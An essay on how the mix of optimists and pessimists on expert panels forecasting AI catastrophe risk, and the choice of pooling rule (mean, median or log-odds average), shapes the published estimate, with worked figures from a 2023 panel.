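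Even near-equal numbers may not produce equal influence. *Gender and Women's Influence in Public Settings* (Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Mattioli, 2015) cites a long study of town meetings in Vermont, where women made up 46% of the people present and 36% of those who spoke, and took 28% of the speaking turns. In some legislatures, men became more hostile as the number of women grew, while in others a few women got as much done as larger groups did elsewhere.

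In the most informative study cited, Karpowitz and Mendelberg randomly assigned people to groups that discussed poverty and income redistribution. They varied the share of women from 20% to 80% and told each group to decide either by majority vote or unanimously. Under majority rule, women in the minority spoke for less than their proportional share of the discussion, and the others rated them as less influential. Women often needed a large majority before they spoke in proportion to their numbers. Under unanimous rule, a lone woman spoke nearly as much as the average man, and adding more women didn't help.

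The effect of an extra seat depended on the decision rule. An AI panel that only collects probabilities needs no such rule, but many panels also write a joint summary. If a simple majority can approve the text, the other ten members of a twelve-person panel can outvote two pessimists on every disputed point. An organiser could let each camp write the account of its own view and require unanimous approval for the rest. That might protect a minority better than a third or fourth seat would.

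Women in a meeting are also an imperfect model for pessimists on a panel. Other members can see who is a woman and may hold stereotypes about women's competence, whereas a pessimist may be the most eminent person on the panel. None of these studies varied the number of experts who held a minority forecast, so none gives a minimum number of seats for an AI panel. Asch's work gives some support for a minimum of two. Beyond that, the number needed depends on how many people it takes to cover the minority's arguments, which varies by subject.

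### Answering alone

If every member answers before hearing from anyone else, the mix of the panel can affect the average but not any member's estimate. Weighting the answers can correct the average. This roughly describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members complete monthly surveys instead of debating in person.

A secret ballot held after discussion removes only some of the group's influence on its members. It protects people who would otherwise go along with the group to avoid disapproval, but their answers still depend on which arguments were made and which were not. After the Colorado discussions, even people's anonymous opinions were more extreme and more alike. If an organiser seats ten optimists and two pessimists and lets them talk for two days, a secret ballot at the end addresses social pressure but not the effects of a one-sided discussion.

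A Delphi study goes further, because its members exchange their reasons anonymously. Nobody can dominate by rank or by talking for longer, and readers can't dismiss an argument because of who made it. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) found evidence of the second danger. People preferred to consult others who shared their politics on tasks unrelated to politics, even when someone else was more accurate.

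The researchers in the sea-ice experiment also tested the effect of labels by displaying the logos of the two main parties at the bottom of the screen in some of the mixed networks. Centola says that the improvement then "vanished completely". That was true of the share of people who got the trend right, but the logos made little difference to the size of conservatives' errors. Their average error fell by 0.56 million square kilometres with the logos and by 0.57 million without them, compared with 0.33 million among those who answered alone.

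Hiding names may work less well for forecasts about AI than for forecasts about sea ice. A forecast of more ice in 2025 didn't reveal a person's party, because a quarter of liberals made the same mistake. A forecast of a 40% chance of catastrophe shows which camp the forecaster belongs to. An organiser could avoid this by circulating the arguments first, without names or numbers, and adding the estimates in a later round, although some members would still recognise a colleague's favourite argument.

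A drawback of anonymity is that members can't tell whether a claim about computer security comes from a specialist or from someone new to the subject. The organiser could attach a short note on the person's relevant experience that doesn't mention their view of the risk.

Even a private interview can influence an expert's answers. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2016) combined 16 elicitations in which 169 experts estimated the future cost of energy technologies. Those who answered in person expressed more uncertainty than those who answered online or by post, and their best-case estimates were more optimistic. If an organiser interviewed optimists in person and pessimists by email, the method alone could create a difference between the camps.

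### People who have heard it all before

Most of the large shifts are among members of the public, who may have been hearing some of the arguments for the first time. Many experts on AI risk already know the other side's arguments, and eight weeks of discussion hardly changed the estimates of the skeptics on the 2023 panel. For people like them, the 5% version of the opening example is probably closer to the truth than the 30% version, and the choice between equal and proportional seats would have little effect on their estimates.

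Experts who have never had to defend their estimates of AI risk may be easier to sway, and a panel of general AI researchers, few of whom specialise in the subject, might include many of them. Fellow panellists could influence them a good deal, and a lopsided panel might settle their opinions before they had heard a strong case from the other side. The mix therefore deserves more care on such a panel than on one of veterans from both camps.

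An experiment could measure how much a panel's mix changes its members' judgments. Organisers would randomly assign experts to panels split six to six or ten to two, then compare how far each camp moved. The sea-ice study used twelve groups for each condition. Matching that with twelve-person panels would take 288 experts, most of the 339 on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which may be why nobody has tried it. An easier step is to collect every member's estimate before the first meeting and after the last, and publish both sets. The first set would record what each member thought before the other members could influence them.

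## What pooling does when one camp outnumbers the other

After the members give their final estimates, the organiser must decide whether and how to combine them into one number. If the camps are far apart, the formula can change the published risk estimate as much as the division of seats can.

### Three pooling rules

The mean of n estimates, p₁ to pₙ, is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n.

If members have different weights, w₁ to wₙ, which add up to one, the mean becomes

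w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, call this linear pooling.

The median is the middle estimate in a list ordered from lowest to highest. With an even number of members, it is halfway between the two middle estimates.

Averaging log-odds takes more steps. The odds of an event are p ÷ (1 − p), so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. The organiser takes the natural logarithm of each member's odds, averages the logarithms to get L, and converts the result back to a probability:

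pooled probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᴸ).

Multiplying the n members' odds together and taking the nth root gives the same answer. For a yes-or-no question, this is what Elkin and Pettigrew call geometric pooling.

To see how a panel's mix affects the result under each rule, suppose every optimist says 0.12% and every pessimist says 20%. These were the final medians of the skeptics and the concerned members on the 2023 panel.

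| Pessimists' share of seats | Mean | Average of log-odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 10.1% |
| 90% | 18.0% | 12.8% | 20% |

Each tenth of the seats that passes from optimists to pessimists raises the mean probability by about two percentage points. If the panel averages log-odds instead, the same change multiplies the pooled odds by about 1.7, so most of the increase in percentage points comes when pessimists already hold most of the seats.

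A minority's estimates have no effect on the median until the minority grows to half the panel, when the median jumps. On a panel of 22, the median is 0.12% with ten pessimists, 10.1% with eleven and 20% with twelve. If one optimist resigned from a balanced panel, the published risk would double.

The choice between the mean and the log-odds average matters less when the camps' forecasts are closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the 2023 panel how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 1% among skeptics and 32% among concerned members. If the camps have equal seats and every member gives their camp's median, the mean is 16.5% and the log-odds average is 6.4%. The mean is therefore about 2.6 times the log-odds average, compared with nearly six times for existential catastrophe.

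### What each rule assumes

Nobody can test these rules on past AI catastrophes, so an organiser has to choose by asking why the estimates differ.

One possibility is that one camp has the right picture of AI and the other has the wrong one. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a reader who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If the reader thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the probability of the event is

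½ × 1% + ½ × 10% = 5.5%,

which is the mean. Averaging the log-odds gives 3.2%. That would be the right answer only for a reader who put about three-quarters of their trust in the expert who said 1%.

Another possibility is random error. A probability can't fall below zero, so mistakes about a small probability have more room to go up than down. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) explains that random error therefore tends to push the mean towards 50%, but not the median or, arguably, the average of log-odds. Suppose a camp's evidence supports a risk of 0.1%, but half its members carelessly say 1% and the other half 0.01%. The mean is 0.5%, five times too high, while the log-odds average is 0.1%.

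In tests on geopolitical forecasts, averaging log-odds has also been more accurate than the mean or the median. This is weak evidence about a panel whose camps' estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, because random error is unlikely to explain such a gap. If an organiser thinks members of the same camp differ mainly by error but the two camps have different views of AI, they could average log-odds within each camp and then take the mean of the two results.

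None of the three rules gives extra credit for agreement. If two experts both say 20%, every rule gives 20%. But suppose that 5% was a reasonable starting point, and that each expert moved from there to 20% because of separate evidence. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 4.75, so someone who had seen both would reach odds of

(1 ÷ 19) × 4.75² ≈ 1.19,

or a probability of 54%. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) shows that if experts' evidence is independent in this way, the correct calculation adds their log-odds contributions to those of the starting point, instead of averaging them. Adding would be reckless on most AI panels, whose members have read many of the same arguments, since it would count the shared evidence again for each of them.

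### Updating a pooled estimate

Some organisers will want to revise the panel's number when new evidence arrives. If they use the mean, the result can depend on whether they pool the estimates before or after accounting for the evidence.

Blake and Yael, one of the 2023 panel's pairs of opponents, provide an example. The mean of their estimates was about 11.6%. If testers find that leading AI models can copy themselves and avoid deactivation, Blake would say 0.22% and Yael 30.5%, for a new mean of 15.4%. But Yael thought this finding 31.5% likely and Blake thought it only 15% likely. Updating the original pooled opinion by the rules of probability takes this into account, and gives Yael a weight of

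31.5 ÷ (31.5 + 15) ≈ 67.7%.

The pooled estimate would then be

0.677 × 30.5% + 0.323 × 0.22% ≈ 20.7%.

An organiser who used a plain mean both times would publish 15.4%, and one who updated the first mean consistently would publish 20.7%. Elkin and Pettigrew think the weights can reasonably change in such cases, because whoever gave the higher probability to what happened now has the better record. The organiser should announce the method beforehand, since each camp will know which one favours it once the result is in.

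Geometric pooling avoids this discrepancy but has a different one. Its answer can depend on how finely the organiser divides up the outcomes. Suppose that two experts both put the risk of catastrophe at 20%. One thinks an accident has a 15% chance of causing it and deliberate misuse a 5% chance, and the other has these two figures the other way round. If the organiser pools their answers for "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the result is 20%. If the organiser pools three outcomes (accident, misuse and neither) and then adds up the first two, the risk is

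2 × √(0.15 × 0.05) ÷ (2 × √(0.15 × 0.05) + 0.8) ≈ 17.8%.

The experts agree on the total, but the pooled total is lower than either expert's estimate. The mean is 20% in both cases. An organiser who plans to average log-odds should therefore fix the list of outcomes before collecting estimates.

### The 22 forecasts from 2023

Real camps aren't unanimous. Rosenberg and colleagues list every member's final estimate in an appendix, so readers can apply the three rules to an actual panel and see how much a few seats would have changed the result.

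The skeptics' final estimates were 0.0001% (twice), 0.02%, 0.07%, 0.1%, 0.12%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.1% and 2%. The concerned members' estimates were 2.4%, 9%, 10%, 17.5%, 18%, 20%, 30% (three times), 35% and 55%.

| Panel | Mean | Median | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 members | 11.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Without the two lowest estimates | 13.1% | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| Without the two highest estimates | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
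| With three more members, all at 5% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 1.4% |

(The mean for all 22 is slightly below the 12.1% implied by the camps' published averages, because the concerned members' listed estimates average 23.4% rather than 23.8%.)

The whole panel's mean is ten times its log-odds average, although both use the same seats and estimates. An organiser who chose the pooling rule after seeing the forecasts could have announced a risk of about one in eight or one in 84 and defended either choice.

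Removing the two members with the lowest estimates also makes both the median and the log-odds average about two and a half times as high. The median rises because the two middle estimates now belong to concerned members, at 2.4% and 9%. It would have risen just as much if the two absent skeptics had been the ones at 1% and 1.1%, since the median depends only on how many people are on each side.

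Adding three people who answer 5%, the median in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, would more than double the panel's median, because their answers fall between the two camps and one of them would become the middle member. The mean and the log-odds average would change much less.

Averaging log-odds within each camp gives 0.06% for the skeptics and 19.5% for the concerned members. The mean of those two figures is 9.8%, fairly close to the 11.9% from a plain mean of all 22 members. For this panel, the rule used within the camps changes the result by about two points. The rule used to combine the camps matters more. Averaging the camps' log-odds, instead of taking the mean of their two figures, divides the result by about three if each camp's figure is a plain mean and by about eight if it is a log-odds average.

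### Estimates close to zero

The skeptics lower the mean by holding half the seats, and their exact estimates have almost no effect on it. Together they contribute 0.2 of the 11.9 percentage points, so if all 11 had said zero, the mean would still have been 11.7%. Budnitz and colleagues make a similar point about seismic studies, where they see little reason to spend time reducing the weight of an expert whose hazard estimate is below average, because doing so won't appreciably affect the mean. A very high estimate does affect it, and the one member at 55% accounts for 2.5 points of the panel's mean.

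Averaging log-odds has the opposite problem. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), which compares the two kinds of pooling for predictions by language models, notes that the logarithmic kind is sensitive to probabilities near zero. Each zero that one of 22 members adds after the decimal point divides the pooled odds by

10^(1/22) ≈ 1.11,

which lowers a small pooled risk by about 10%. It makes no difference whether the member goes from 1% to 0.1% or from one in a million to one in ten million.

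This matters more because people struggle to tell such small probabilities apart. One of the two skeptics who forecast 0.0001% wrote of "endlessly arguing with myself over the appropriate number of zeroes" and admitted that the final choice had very little logic behind it. Another skeptic started at 0.2%, then worked through a series of questions whose answers implied a risk about 100 times lower. This person had been "hedging up", partly from a dislike of forecasting 0%, and settled on 0.1%. If they had followed the calculation strictly, they would have given 0.002%, and the panel's log-odds average would have been 1.0% instead of 1.2%.

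A typing mistake could have changed the average more. Rosenberg and colleagues list one skeptic's starting estimate as 0.0000001%, which the skeptic later corrected to 0.0001%. Without that correction, the final log-odds average would have been 0.9%. If the skeptic had answered exactly zero, the average would have been zero regardless of the other 21 people's answers.

An organiser could set a floor and raise any estimate below it to that level. With a floor of 0.01%, the log-odds average of the 22 forecasts is 1.8%. With a floor of 0.1%, it is 2.4%. The floor is therefore another choice to make before anyone answers. A better precaution is to ask anyone whose estimate is extremely close to 0% or 100% how likely they think they are to be wrong about the whole subject. The question applies at both ends because extra nines near 100% have the same effect as extra zeros near 0%.

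### Equal seats with unequal weights

With the mean, an organiser can seat the camps equally and still estimate the average opinion of the field. The calculation uses each camp's average, p̄, and its share of the field, W:

estimate = W₁ × p̄₁ + W₂ × p̄₂.

Suppose that a field is 80% optimists and 20% pessimists, and that the two camps resemble those on the 2023 panel, with averages of 0.46% and 23.4%. The estimate is

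0.8 × 0.46% + 0.2 × 23.4% ≈ 5.0%.

The number of seats doesn't appear in this formula. It affects only the precision of the estimate, because a camp's average is less reliable when it comes from fewer people. If the organiser draws members at random within each camp, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is

W₁² × s₁² ÷ n₁ + W₂² × s₂² ÷ n₂,

where s is the standard deviation of estimates within a camp and n is the camp's number of seats. On the 2023 panel, s was 0.64 percentage points for the skeptics and 14.7 for the concerned members. With five seats each, the variance is

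0.8² × 0.64² ÷ 5 + 0.2² × 14.7² ÷ 5 ≈ 1.8,

so the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. With eight optimists and two pessimists, it is about 2.1 points. A reweighted balanced panel would therefore measure this field's average opinion more precisely than a panel that mirrors the field.

The calculation depends on knowing each camp's share of the field. In the example, each percentage point of error in the pessimists' share moves the estimate by about 0.23 points. If the assumed share is 20% but the true share is 30%, the estimate is 2.3 points too low, more than the standard error of either panel. Surveys have put the share of pessimists anywhere from 17% to 58%, so an organiser may gain more from a good survey of the field than from allocating seats carefully.

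The formula also needs an average forecast for people in the middle, which a panel recruited from the two ends of opinion, as in 2023, can't provide. Suppose that 40% of a field resembles the skeptics, 20% resembles the concerned members, and the other 40% have an average forecast of 4%. The field's average is about 6.5%. An organiser who left out the middle and gave the skeptics a weight of two-thirds and the concerned members one-third would get 8.1%.

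Weighting doesn't work in the same way for a median. An ordinary median counts heads, so the organiser has nowhere to enter the camps' shares. Nor can the organiser take each camp's median and average the two with weights. With the 2023 medians and an 80–20 field, that gives

0.8 × 0.12% + 0.2 × 20% ≈ 4.1%,

but if both camps were unanimous at those figures, the field's median would be 0.12%.

The organiser can correct for this with a weighted median, giving each of the 11 skeptics a weight of 80% ÷ 11, or about 7.3%, and each concerned member 20% ÷ 11, or about 1.8%. The organiser then lists the estimates from lowest to highest and adds up the weights until they pass 50%. That happens at the seventh skeptic, so the weighted median is that skeptic's estimate of 0.2%. Unlike the panel's ordinary median of 2.2%, this is a fair attempt at the field's median, though it still depends on knowing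 each camp's share of the field.

An organiser can also reweight an average of log-odds by multiplying each camp's average log-odds by its share of the field, adding the results and converting the sum to a probability. For the same 80–20 field, this gives 0.20%, compared with 5.0% for the weighted mean of probabilities. Both methods correct for the seating, but their results differ by a factor of 25.

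Recent papers on combining forecasts from language models set the weights in other ways. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) learns them from past forecasts, for both linear and log-odds pooling. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, the models place wagers, and larger wagers earn more weight. Both methods work best when outcomes are known soon enough to show who was right, so neither helps much with a forecast about 2100.

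### The most precise split of seats

If weights can correct the estimate for any split, the organiser is free to pick the split with the lowest variance. Giving one more seat to a camp that has n members lowers its part of the variance by about

W² × s² ÷ n².

As long as an extra seat would do more good in one camp than in the other, the organiser should move a seat there. The best split is the one at which both camps would benefit equally, so that

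W₁ × s₁ ÷ n₁ = W₂ × s₂ ÷ n₂.

Each camp should therefore get seats in proportion to its share of the field multiplied by the spread of its estimates (W × s). Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation.

In the example, W × s is 0.8 × 0.64 ≈ 0.5 for the optimists and 0.2 × 14.7 ≈ 2.9 for the pessimists, so the pessimists should have 85% of the seats even though they make up a fifth of the field. The optimists' estimates all lie between zero and 2%, so a couple of optimists are enough to estimate their average well. The pessimists' estimates range from 2.4% to 55%, so the average of only two pessimists could easily be misleading.

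On the log-odds scale, the order reverses and the skeptics' estimates vary more. Their highest estimate was 20,000 times their lowest, while the concerned members' highest was only about 23 times their lowest. The standard deviation of the log-odds was 3.45 among skeptics and 1.04 among concerned members. W × s is 2.8 for the optimists and 0.2 for the pessimists, so the optimists should have 93% of the seats.

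The table shows the typical error for several ten-person panels, all with weights that match an 80–20 field.

| Optimists to pessimists | Standard error of the weighted mean | Typical error in the log-odds average, as odds |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 2.9 points | too high or low by a factor of 2.6 |
| 8 to 2 | 2.1 points | too high or low by a factor of 2.7 |
| 5 to 5 | 1.3 points | too high or low by a factor of 3.4 |
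| 2 to 8 | 1.1 points | too high or low by a factor of 7.0 |

For the mean, the best panel has two optimists and eight pessimists, the reverse of a proportional panel. For the log-odds average, the best panel has even more optimists than a proportional one.

Allocating seats in proportion to each camp's size is best only if both camps' estimates are equally spread out. When one camp is outnumbered four to one, as the pessimists are here, equal seats are best only if its estimates are four times as spread out as the other camp's. The pessimists' spread was 23 times the optimists' on the probability scale and less than a third of the optimists' on the log-odds scale.

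These figures rest on only 11 people per camp, none chosen at random, and the recruitment thresholds limited how far estimates within a camp could differ. The direction of the result is fairly robust, though. Leaving out the two optimists who estimated 0.0001% cuts their camp's spread on the log-odds scale by more than half, but the best panel would still give optimists about 85% of the seats.

An organiser can't always use the most precise split. The calculation minimises the error in measuring the field's opinion, which may be wrong about AI, and it doesn't account for what happens when people talk. A panel of nine optimists and one pessimist might suit a survey that members complete alone, but not a discussion. A more even split often loses little precision. For the mean, equal seats raise the standard error from 1.1 points to 1.3.

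### Publishing more than one number

An organiser doesn't have to pool the camps. Recent studies of AI forecasts often report groups separately. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares five groups: academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports groups separately for its monthly panel. On its spring 2026 question about eight-hour software tasks, the median member of the public gave 2037, seven years later than the median expert. A combined date would have hidden that gap and would have depended on how many people from each group took part.

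Those are occupational groups or forecasters chosen for their record, and each may contain both optimists and pessimists. A single median for the experts can hide a split among them. To avoid this, a report can show the spread as well. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* plots a shaded band that covers the central half of respondents' forecasts along with a median. Reported by camp, the 2023 panel's results would look like this:

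| | Median | Range of the middle seven members | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.12% | 0.02% to 1% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned members | 20% | 10% to 30% | 2.4% to 55% |

Keeping the camps apart is also useful when members estimate dates. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) notes that linear pooling often produces a distribution with several peaks, because each opinion keeps its influence. The camps on the 2023 panel disagreed by about four centuries on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. If members had given full probability distributions, their linear pool might have had one peak for each camp. A single average date would fall between the peaks, perhaps in a century that neither camp considered especially likely.

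Some philosophers would express the group's opinion as a range. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a rule under which two people who say 20% and 40% hold a collective opinion of "20% to 40%", as well as one that keeps only the separate estimates. Elkin, in *Regret Averse Opinion Aggregation*, defends a similar approach with an argument about bets. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AI causes a catastrophe, and a group with one skeptic at 0.12% and one concerned member at 20% adopts their mean of about 10%. The group should be willing to buy or sell the ticket for about $10. The skeptic, who values the ticket at 12 cents, would regret buying it, and the concerned member, who values it at $20, would regret selling it. If the group instead buys only at 12 cents or less and sells only at $20 or more, neither member will regret the price.

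But a group with those prices would hardly ever trade, and an official may find such a wide range equally hard to act on. A range also gives a lot of power to the people at its ends. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that someone who knows the group will publish a range can submit an extreme number and make the result almost meaningless. The 2023 panel's full range, from 0.0001% to 55%, is already close to meaningless.

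The organiser can give a more useful range by reporting each camp's average and then the combined figure for every plausible split of the field. The table does this for the 22 forecasts, using the lowest and highest shares of pessimists found in surveys, with equal weights for comparison. Those surveys divided the camps differently from the 2023 panel, so the results are only illustrative.

| Weight given to the concerned camp | Weighted mean | Weighted median | Weighted average of log-odds |
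|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 4.4% | 0.2% | 0.17% |
| 50% | 11.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| 58% | 13.7% | 9% | 1.9% |

A reader with a decision to make can turn the calculation round and ask how much weight the concerned camp would need. Suppose that an official would support a costly new rule if the risk were at least 10%. With the mean, the risk reaches that level when the concerned camp's weight is

(10 − 0.46) ÷ (23.4 − 0.46) ≈ 42%.

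The official only needs to decide whether the concerned camp's weight should be above or below 42%. Headcounts are one way to decide, but the official may prefer to judge the camps' arguments. If the organiser averages log-odds instead of probabilities, the concerned camp needs a weight of about 87% before the risk reaches 10%, so a report that offers this test should give the threshold for both averaging rules.
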